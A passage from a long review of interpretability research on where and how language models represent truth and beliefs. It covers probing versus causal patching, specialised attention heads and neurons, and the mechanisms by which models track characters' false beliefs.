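| The model doesn't use the information | Change it at that layer and token, and see whether the output changes |

The distinction between computing and reformatting is vague. If the vector at layer 12 already determines which option the model will choose, turning that vector into the letter B could count as either.

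Probes can often read information that has no effect on the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues could read whether an answer was correct even at tokens where steering did not change the stated confidence. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 yes-or-no questions about validity, although a probe's AUROC rose from at most 0.60 in the first layers to about 0.95 by layer 16. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. Probes could easily read the count from final-layer activations, which had no effect on the output, but could barely read it from some middle-layer activations that did affect the model's count.

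Researchers also cannot tell from a probe alone which features affect a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the sparse autoencoder features best aligned with Bürger and colleagues' truth probe were not necessarily the ones that did. Probing layers one at a time can also miss a belief entirely, as with the small models whose belief states were readable only from all their layers together.

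### Do the layers match across models?

For multiple-choice answers, the critical layer hardly depends on the questions. Chen and colleagues used science and medicine questions with a user's opinion, while Joswin and colleagues used medical exam questions with an expert's hint. In the two models they share, the layers agree:

| Model | Layers in the model | Right answer first readable (Chen and colleagues) | Hinted answer takes over (Joswin and colleagues) |
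| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 18 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | not tested | 29 |

The position differs between models, however, from just over halfway through the network in Llama to about four-fifths of the way through in Qwen. The layer where truth is easiest to read also varies, and was between 36% and 63% of the way through across Vicidomini's 14 small models. A layer that works well for a probe in one model is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use in another.

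The order of the steps is more consistent across models. In all three models that Chen and colleagues tested, the opinion reached the last token earlier than the answer did. Kumaran and colleagues found the same sequence for confidence in Qwen 2.5 7B as in Gemma. Truth directions for simple facts transferred poorly to counting in all four models that Poulis and colleagues tested.

Layers can carry out steps in order without each handling a different kind of belief. Vicidomini looked for such a division of labour in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the readability of truth rose smoothly to a single peak at layer 16. Combining probes from every layer raised the AUROC only to 0.646, from 0.627 for the best single layer. That test covered only one kind of judgement. A stronger one would follow a fact, a user's opinion and the model's confidence through the same prompts, and check whether disrupting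 a given layer affects only one of them.

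## Do particular attention heads or neurons carry particular kinds of belief?

A layer contains many attention heads and thousands of neurons, which could each handle different kinds of belief even if the layer handles every kind. Researchers have reported heads for truthfulness, stored facts, information in the prompt and political perspective, as well as neurons for hallucination and for law. Some of these labels mean only that a probe can read something from the component, while others mean that removing it changes the model's answers.

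### Steering the heads with the best probes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the source of the steering method in the earlier experiment with random heads, was an early attempt to find heads related to truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues paired each TruthfulQA question with each of its right and wrong answers, giving 5,918 pairs. They recorded the output of every head in LLaMA-7B at the last token and trained a linear probe on each head to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate.

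A probe that read all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so the other heads added almost nothing to the best one. It seems more likely that many heads contain overlapping information than that the best head alone contains nearly all of it, because many of the other heads also had accurate probes.

The researchers then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each one's output every time the model wrote a token:

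new output = old output + α × σ × θ

θ is the head's difference-of-means direction from false answers to true ones, σ is how much the output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the steering. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, steering raised truthfulness multiplied by informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Steering therefore changed what Alpaca wrote much more than how it ranked a fixed list of answers.

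Steering only the chosen heads raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while steering every head raised it to 35.4%. But *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found that random heads often do just as well with better steering vectors, so the gain is not evidence that the chosen heads encode truth.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) applied the same approach to political perspective in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They had three chat models write as US lawmakers and trained probes on the attention heads to predict each lawmaker's position on a standard liberal–conservative scale. The most accurate probes were mainly in the middle layers, and they also predicted the slant of news outlets that the models imitated. Steering these heads made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

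The probes' transfer from politicians to newspapers suggests that they had learned more than facts about individual lawmakers. However, they tracked a perspective the prompt told the model to adopt, which may not be the model's own view. Successful steering is no better evidence of where political perspective is encoded than it is of where truth is encoded.

### Heads for memory and heads for context

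Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The model's stored answer is Paris, but the prompt gives Rome. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed that different heads promote the two answers. Memory heads bring in stored knowledge, context heads copy from the prompt, and both kinds are mostly in the middle and late layers.

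They scored each head's support for the prompt's answer in three steps:

1. Run the prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it again with a placeholder instead of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run with every head fixed at its original output, except for one head, which gets its output from the second run.

The head's score is how much the difference between the two probabilities, "Rome" minus "Paris", falls as a result. If the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, the head scores 0.2. A similar procedure finds the heads that support the stored answer.

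The researchers then set the outputs of heads that favour the prompt to zero, which raised the share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% on average across eight models. Doing the same to heads that favour stored answers raised the average share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers on other subjects, but by different amounts. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

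These are large effects, but a head can make the stored answer more likely without storing it. How the model reaches an answer also depends on the prompt. When the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time, apparently by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the prompt changes. They gave the small model Gemma-2b either a single false sentence about a capital or a whole paragraph of coherent false evidence. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case:

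| Head removed | Change in probability of the prompt's answer, one false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt contains one false sentence, all four heads work against the prompt's answer. That would make them memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense, although Li, Chen and Tong call them context heads. When the prompt contains a false paragraph instead, two of the four heads support the prompt's answer.

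Part of this reversal may come from the starting probabilities. After the paragraph, the model almost always gives the false answer, so damage to nearly any component may make that answer less likely. Removing almost any attention or MLP layer did raise the probability of the stored answer in these cases. But removing the first two heads in the table still made the false answer more likely, so the starting probabilities don't fully explain the reversal.

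The effects of removing several heads also don't simply add up. With the false paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, and removing other heads changes that.

Even so, Li, Chen and Tong built their own control method on a few heads whose effect has the same sign in every type of conflict. The model runs twice, and the second run adds scaled copies of those heads' outputs from the first. This nearly always restored the stored answer, even after a false paragraph. So some heads do seem to specialise in either memory or context, but a list made from one kind of prompt will also include heads whose role changes with other kinds of prompt.

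### Intermediate facts and final answers

Questions that require two facts in a row offer another way to look for specialised heads. To name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, a model needs the fact that Santos is Portuguese and then the name of Portugal's head of state. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested all 720 heads of GPT-2 Large on 100 such cases. They changed the person in the prompt, restored one head's original output, and measured how much of the model's lost preference for the right answer returned. They did this separately for the intermediate fact and the final answer.

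Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of the loss in either test. The researchers classed a head as specialised if one effect was more than twice the other:

| Group | Number of heads | Median layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly the intermediate fact | 14 | 23 |
| Mainly the final answer | 9 | 31 |
| Both | 31 | not reported |

The sizes of the groups depend on the cut-off. A head with effects of 0.021 and 0.010 counts as specialised, but it would count as shared if the larger effect were 0.019. The difference in depth is better evidence that heads specialise to some extent, because randomly reassigning the labels rarely produced a gap of eight layers (p = 0.016).

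However, the researchers measured the intermediate fact by asking for it directly in a separate question. The 31 shared heads therefore help answer two different questions, but they may not handle both facts while the model answers the longer one. Zhao and colleagues describe the labels as biases, not as a division into separate modules.

Their editing experiment suggests that heads matter for using a fact as well as recalling it. They traced the components involved in answering a multi-step question, including attention heads, and trained only those components on a new fact. In 1,000 test cases, the edited model answered 67.7% of multi-step questions correctly. When they trained only the MLPs, the model answered 58.9% of direct questions about the new fact correctly, but 26.0% of multi-step questions. Training an equally large random set of connections gave 15.1% on multi-step questions,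 so the result depends on which parts they trained.

### A few heads for one kind of lookup

The strongest recent evidence for specialised heads comes from a much narrower task. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), then asked for one of the two. The model only has to copy the answer from the prompt, so the task doesn't test stored knowledge.

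They first removed heads one at a time to find those the lookup depended on. They then swapped each leading head's output between a lookup question and a control question about the same record, to see whether the answer's probability changed. They kept a head only if it also mattered more for lookups than for control questions, such as what "IP" stands for. Finally, they discarded heads where a probe responded to network vocabulary alone.

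Between one and nine heads survived in each model. A classifier that used only these heads recognised lookups with at least 99.5% accuracy. The researchers also tested single "neurons", which here means single numbers in a head's output and not MLP neurons:

| Model | Heads kept, out of those tested | AUROC of kept heads on an independent dataset | AUROC of best neuron on original data | AUROC of best neuron on the independent dataset |
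| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 of 128 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 1,152 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 128 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 of 280 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 of 224 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.463 |

In three models, a single neuron recognised lookups perfectly in the original data, but all the single-neuron classifiers got worse on the new data, and three of them fell below chance. Classifiers that used a head's full output transferred well. We would expect this if the signal lies along a direction that combines many of the numbers in a head's output, and each number tracks the signal only in some kinds of text.

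A few heads are enough to recognise a lookup, but others are involved too. A second search method found a set of heads whose removal did as much damage, even though that set shared only three to five heads with the 20 that the first method had listed before its final filter.

It is also doubtful that these heads are specific to network information. In more natural prompts, the classifiers flagged all 25 positive cases but also 13 of the 25 negative ones, including unrelated retrieval questions. In both Gemma models, they flagged every question that asked for an address, even when the prompt contained no record. The heads may therefore be more general context heads, whose outputs show that the model has to look something up. The classifiers detect that a lookup is taking place, but not which address the model has found.

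### Neurons that predict mistakes

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, that is, give a plausible but false answer. These neurons already predict hallucinations in the base model, before chat training. Changing their activity affected over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a prompt too readily. The neurons may therefore affect how readily a model answers more than whether it represents the answer as true.

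The selection method can return a small set of neurons even when others carry almost the same signal. It uses a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the training loss. This pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights form the reported set. If two neurons carry nearly identical signals, the classifier needs only one of them, and a small change in the data can determine which one it selects.

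*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the procedure and confirmed much of the original result. The selected neurons predicted hallucinations well, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did, across five random seeds. But they were representatives of larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets. The method therefore finds informative neurons with some influence, but only a sample of those in a wider pattern.

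The same selection problem affects a study of attention heads. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how narrowly each head focuses its attention:

concentration = log(number of tokens) − entropy of the attention weights

An attention head can be scored by how concentrated its attention is. With four tokens, the score is 0 if the head attends to all of them equally and log 4, or about 1.39, if it attends to only one. A classifier with an L1 penalty used these scores to predict whether an answer was correct. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.95.

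The classifier selected no head for all four datasets, though it selected one head in Mistral-7B for three. This is only weak evidence against a general signal, because the penalty may lead the classifier to pick different heads that carry the same information. Van Dijk also found no combination of layer number and head number that the classifier selected in all three models. This is even weaker evidence, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads that do the same job in different models can have different numbers.

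In a more informative test, van Dijk left out the 50 heads with the largest weights, and the classifier's AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.858 to 0.872. The remaining heads evidently contain much of the same information. But this test removed the heads only from the classifier's input, so it doesn't show whether the model needs them.

### Neurons for truth and for law

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the more direct claim in *Truth Neurons* that some neurons encode truthfulness whatever the subject. Suppressing neurons they had found with TruthfulQA lowered scores on that dataset and on other benchmarks, so the neurons matter beyond one set of questions. But suppressing neurons that help a model answer questions in general would have the same effect. A useful control would be to suppress the same neurons during a task that doesn't depend on truth, such as completing a rhyme. Performance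 should fall much less than on the benchmarks if the neurons encode truth, but about as much if they support general language ability.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three legal benchmarks and four other tasks, including medicine and mathematics. For each task, they scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the probability of the right answer. They then suppressed the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons.

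Accuracy usually fell almost to zero. On Chinese legal questions, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 0%, but only to 59.9% when the same number of random neurons were suppressed. These were multiple-choice questions, so even guessing should get some right. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so it can't show that the model had lost its knowledge of the law in particular.

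The random control was also less stable than it should be. On a Swiss law exam, suppressing random neurons raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.6% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 35.0% to 9.8%. With changes this large, a single random set isn't enough for comparison. The near-total collapses still stand out, but smaller effects would be hard to interpret.

The researchers got better evidence of specialisation by excluding the neurons that mattered for all seven tasks. GPT-OSS-20B had none of these, Qwen3-8B had 316 out of 5,529 and Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055 out of 5,570. Suppressing a task's remaining neurons then harmed only that task. The neuron sets for the three legal benchmarks also overlapped relatively often, although the benchmarks covered different countries. So some neurons seem to matter more for law than for other subjects, but a model may need them to read or reason about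 legal text without storing any particular legal belief in them.

### Predicts, writes or is needed

To say that a head carries a belief could mean that its output predicts what the model treats as true. It could mean that the head writes this information into the residual stream, where later components can use it. Or it could mean that the model needs the head to give the right answer. Three invented heads show how these can come apart:

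| Head (illustrative) | Does its output differ between true and false statements? | Does it add anything along the truth direction? | Does removing it change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No, because another head adds the same thing |
| C | No | No | Yes |

A probe would pick out heads A and B, while removing one head at a time would pick out only C. Head A is possible because probes like those in inference-time intervention read a head's output before a matrix passes it to the residual stream. That matrix may discard the difference between true and false. Head B is possible because backup heads can take over when it is removed. Head C might provide information that every answer requires, such as that the question asks for a country.

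Writing is the least studied of the three, although it is easy to measure once researchers have found a direction. A head's contribution along a direction v is the dot product of v with the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim about how heads write concepts. The researchers gave models a few descriptions paired with words, then tested whether they could name the concept behind a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They report that attention heads in early to middle layers build up a subspace that represents the concept, and that later layers use it to predict the word, but they do not assign each concept its own head.

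A head could pass all three tests and still not be a belief head, because it might do the same for many other kinds of content. Kadir and colleagues combined prediction and removal with controls for other content, but their classifiers still confused network lookups with other retrieval questions. A convincing truth head would have to write a signal that changes with the model's own judgement of what is true, including when that judgement is wrong. Removing the head, along with any backups, should impair the model's judgements of truth but not its grammar or its ability to copy from the prompt. Claims about heads that track what another person believes need similar controls.

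## How does a model keep track of what someone else believes?

To follow a story, a reader has to keep what is true in it apart from what each character thinks is true. Psychologists test this ability, part of what they call theory of mind, with the false-belief task. In a version written for language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one ending and misses it in the other:

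| Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it if she saw the swap? | Does Noor believe it if she missed the swap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

A model that tracked only the facts would answer every question about Noor's beliefs correctly if she saw the swap and incorrectly if she missed it.

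### The narrator's view and the character's view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both points of view in the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. They gave the model stories like Noor's from the BigToM dataset, each followed by a statement, and trained linear probes on every head's output at the last token. The probes could decode the narrator's view, meaning whether the statement was true in the story, from many heads in all but the first layers. Probes for the character's view did no better than guessing on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers.

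The character's view is harder to read because it depends on how two facts combine. Let *t* be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let *s* be 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. Her verdict is then *t* × *s*, much like the part of the truth signal that reverses with "not". If a head carried only *t* and *s*, as two separate features, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases (75%) right. An accuracy above 80% suggests that the model has already combined the two, although the margin over 75% is small given that this is the best of many heads.

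The researchers then steered the heads with the most accurate probes, using inference-time intervention, and measured how often the model answered correctly:

| Direction added | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true in the story" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
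| Towards "true for the character, false in the story" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Steering towards the character's view had no effect, while steering towards a disagreement between character and narrator helped a lot. But the second direction may just make the model more likely to treat the character as mistaken. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered it on true ones from 0.73 to 0.63, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right barely changed (0.37 to 0.38). That share nearly doubled in Mistral, but Mistral started with a heavy bias towards the facts. If it already distinguished the two endings to some extent, simply offsetting that bias could produce such a gain.

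### Size, chat training and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on the residual streams of 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models. Probes could read the narrator's view almost from the first layers, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. They could read the character's view only from the middle layers, and their accuracy depended much more on the model, at about 60% for Pythia-12B and 80% for Llama-2-13B. Fine-tuning as a chat assistant raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but very little in Llama-2-70B.

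A score of 95% from such a tiny model suggests that a probe can identify the narrator's view through a simple shortcut. The coworker swaps the milk in both endings, so the true statement always names the second kind of milk. A probe may only need to detect whether the statement matches the first or second kind mentioned, but no shortcut this simple works for the character's view.

In the first of the study's two controls, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance. This is a weak test, because no probe can predict random labels for stories it hasn't seen. The second, more informative control reduced the activations to a small number of principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The probes kept most of their accuracy, so their success doesn't depend on having thousands of inputs to choose from.

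Small changes to the prompt affected the character's view far more than the narrator's. Ten random tokens before the statement lowered the probes' accuracy for the character's view, as did an irrelevant second statement from another story. Accuracy for the narrator's view stayed at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. Stating Noor's initial belief outright improved accuracy for her view. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, though it should have removed an ambiguity, since Noor did once correctly believe that the pitcher held oat milk.

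Bortoletto and colleagues also corrected many wrong answers by steering the residual stream with a difference-of-means vector computed from right and wrong completions. In Llama-2-13B-chat, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues' method improved one and worsened the other. However, the vector might push the model towards correct answers in general rather than towards the character's perspective. Adding it to questions unrelated to beliefs would help to distinguish the two.

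The unedited models were also much worse at predicting a character's actions than at reporting the character's beliefs. Llama-2-70B correctly reported what a mistaken character believed 87% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do next only 52% of the time. Editing raised these figures to 97% and 80%.

### First and second

Probes can detect what a character believes without showing how the model works it out. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes much of that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using very short stories. In one, Bob pours beer into an opaque bottle, and Carla then pours coffee into an opaque cup.

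The model is prompted to say what one character believes is in one container, using only what that character did and what they could see, and to answer "unknown" if that isn't enough to tell. It answered correctly about 95% of the time.

According to the researchers, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which labels it as the first or second of its type. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".

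The model then uses the labels to retrieve information through a "lookback". It places one copy of a label (the address) beside information it may need (the payload) and another copy (the pointer) at a later token. An attention head matches the two copies and retrieves the payload. This makes sense for a model that has to read the story before it reaches the question.

Answering "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes two lookbacks:

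1. In the binding lookback, the question places "second character, second container" at the last token. The same pair of labels is stored at the word "coffee", next to the label "second drink". The match brings "second drink" to the last token.
2. In the answer lookback, "second drink" matches the label stored at "coffee", and this match brings back the word itself.

### Getting the model to answer "beer"

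The evidence comes from patching experiments that each used 80 pairs of stories. The model normally answered the questions about all these stories correctly. In the example, the correct answer is "coffee". For most of the tests, the researchers took activations from a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water. When asked about Carla's cup in this story, the model answers "tea".

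Suppose we copy the last token's vector from the second story into the first. If the vector already contains the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer", which is the right answer to neither question. Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

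Two similar experiments tested the binding lookback:

| What the researchers replaced | Layers where it worked | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vectors at the names and containers, with those at the drinks held fixed | 20 to 34 | beer |
| The vectors at the drinks, taken from a story with the same words but the sentences in reverse order | 33 to 38 | beer |
| The vector at the last token | 34 to 52 | beer |
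| The vector at the last token | after 56 | tea |

In the second row, the researchers replaced the vector at "beer" with another vector at "beer", and likewise for "coffee". The answer changed even though only the labels differed. The first-row result depends on holding the drinks fixed, because otherwise the pointer and the address change together and still match, so the model keeps outputting "coffee".

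These results are unusually convincing because the account predicts a specific wrong answer that simple damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. The account is less complete for questions such as what Carla believes the bottle contains. "Second character, first container" matches neither drink, which fits the right answer, "unknown". But the algorithm Prakash and colleagues describe covers only successful matches, so it doesn't explain how a failed match leads the model to answer "unknown".

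### When one character can see the other

Some of the stories add a line such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee. The researchers propose a third lookback, the visibility lookback, in which the model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom. Later tokens use this label to fetch information about the person being watched.

To test this, they took a story where the character could not see the other and patched in activations from a story where the character could. They then checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither worked alone, but patching both together did. On the lookback account, patching only one fails in these layers because it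 changes only the pointer or only the address, so the two no longer match.

The gap could also arise if several heads copied the information gradually between layers 24 and 31, because patching either place alone would then change only part of it. The visibility lookback therefore has weaker support than the other two. Its payload is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues have initial evidence that the payload is the watched character's ordering label, but they say that stories with two characters can't settle this.

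### What kind of unit is this?

These experiments study subspaces of the residual stream, each at a particular token and over a particular range of layers. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report that the subspace for the labels stored at the drinks has 14 dimensions, and the one for the labels at the names and containers has 167. Attention heads move the labels, but the researchers don't assign the belief to any of them. They compared the heads' weights with the subspaces used in the answer lookback and found the closest matches in later layers, as we would expect from the patching results.

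The model keeps the parts of a belief such as "Carla believes that the cup contains coffee" at the positions of the story's words, with labels that show which parts belong together, and combines them when asked a question. No single place seems to hold anything like the whole statement. The belief is therefore distributed in a further sense, and in this case we know something about how its parts connect.

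It is less clear that the parts make up a belief. No character in the Bob and Carla stories is wrong about a drink, because each container gets one drink and keeps it. The right answer is always either the real drink or "unknown". Without a visibility sentence, a model could ignore the word "believe" and look up who filled what. Adding visibility sentences also tests whether the model can track what a character knows, but still doesn't test whether it can track a mistaken belief.

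Prakash and colleagues partly address this by testing BigToM stories, which do contain false beliefs. Patching the last token worked at similar layers, redirecting the lookup at layers 33 to 51 and replacing the answer itself after layer 59. But the subspaces differed from those in the Bob and Carla stories, so the model seems to follow a similar procedure without reusing the same directions. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all of their experiments on BigToM.

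### Order of mention without beliefs

Models seem to use a similar system of labels for questions that don't mention belief. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the last token's vector changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou calls the average of this change over many lists an ordinal vector.

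Zhou then added the vector to a question about the first fact in a new list of four facts with different names and foods. If the vector means "the second fact", the model should answer with the second food in the new list. Vectors for moving between any two of the four positions picked out the intended fact in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

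This result also clears up an ambiguity in the stories about Bob and Carla. Carla is both the second character and the subject of the second fact, so those stories can't show which of the two positions a label marks. Zhou separated them with lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", in which Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone like Carol, the last token's vector was closer to the usual pattern for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in at least 96% of cases. In Qwen, a steering vector chosen by the order of facts worked 65.3% of the time, and one chosen by the order of names never did. Zhou measured only the vector after the question, so names could still have their own labels in the story's text.

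The two studies differ on how widely models reuse these directions across texts. Prakash and colleagues found different subspaces in their two sets of stories. Zhou's vectors carried over between six relations, such as eating, and partly from lists to short paragraphs, where the success rate was 44.5% in Qwen and 14.0% in Llama. So models probably reuse the same directions more across similar texts than across different ones.

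Models also seem to learn this system early. At 5 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B's vectors followed the name in the question. By 42 billion, they followed the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### "I believe that..."

Language models can fail to keep track of a belief even when someone states it directly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 13,000 questions. In some of these, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. The models confirmed false beliefs 54.4% of the time when the believer was the user and 80.7% of the time when it was someone else.

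The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs dropped from 98.2% to 64.4% when the beliefs were false, and DeepSeek R1's dropped from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

Chat training may have taught these models to correct users' mistakes, even when the user had asked about something else. This explanation is likelier than an inability to tell a belief from a fact, which should have made them do about as badly with other people's false beliefs. Such correction is the reverse of sycophancy, because the model's answer replaces the user's opinion. The test measures only what the models write, so they may have encoded the user's belief correctly and still replied "no".

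### One mechanism or two?

Several of these findings suggest that models use some of the same mechanisms for the facts and for what a character believes. Some of Mistral's middle-layer heads carried both the narrator's view and the character's, and steering away from the narrator's view changed answers about the character's. The lookup for Carla's belief also resembles the lookup for what Bob eats. But the narrator's view becomes readable earlier and is much less sensitive to wording. Both sets of findings would make sense if the model first works out what happened and then adjusts for what the character saw, as in the product *t* × *s*.

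None of this directly concerns the model's own beliefs. What is in Noor's pitcher is a fact only within the story, although Zhu and colleagues treat the narrator's view of it as the model's own belief. A better test would use a character who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If shifting the model's own belief about that claim also changed its answer about what the character thinks, the model would be using some of the same machinery for both. Role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues give some reason to expect that the machinery is separate, because training a model to speak as Darwin barely changed how a truth probe scored Darwin's false beliefs.

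We also don't know how far the results extend beyond very simple stories. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B showed the same patterns as Llama-3-70B, but the researchers had chosen all three because they did well on the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered only 31% of the questions with visibility sentences. When the stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks, even the chosen models couldn't reliably handle the visibility sentences, so the researchers tested only the binding and answer lookbacks, and only in Qwen.

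The labels may work less well in longer texts. In Zhou's lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later positions lay closer together, and steering worked best for the first fact and usually worse towards the middle. Zhou notes that models also retrieve facts in other ways when lists are long. A label like "the second fact" would be a poor guide to what anyone believes in a novel or a long conversation, where people change their minds and learn things secondhand.
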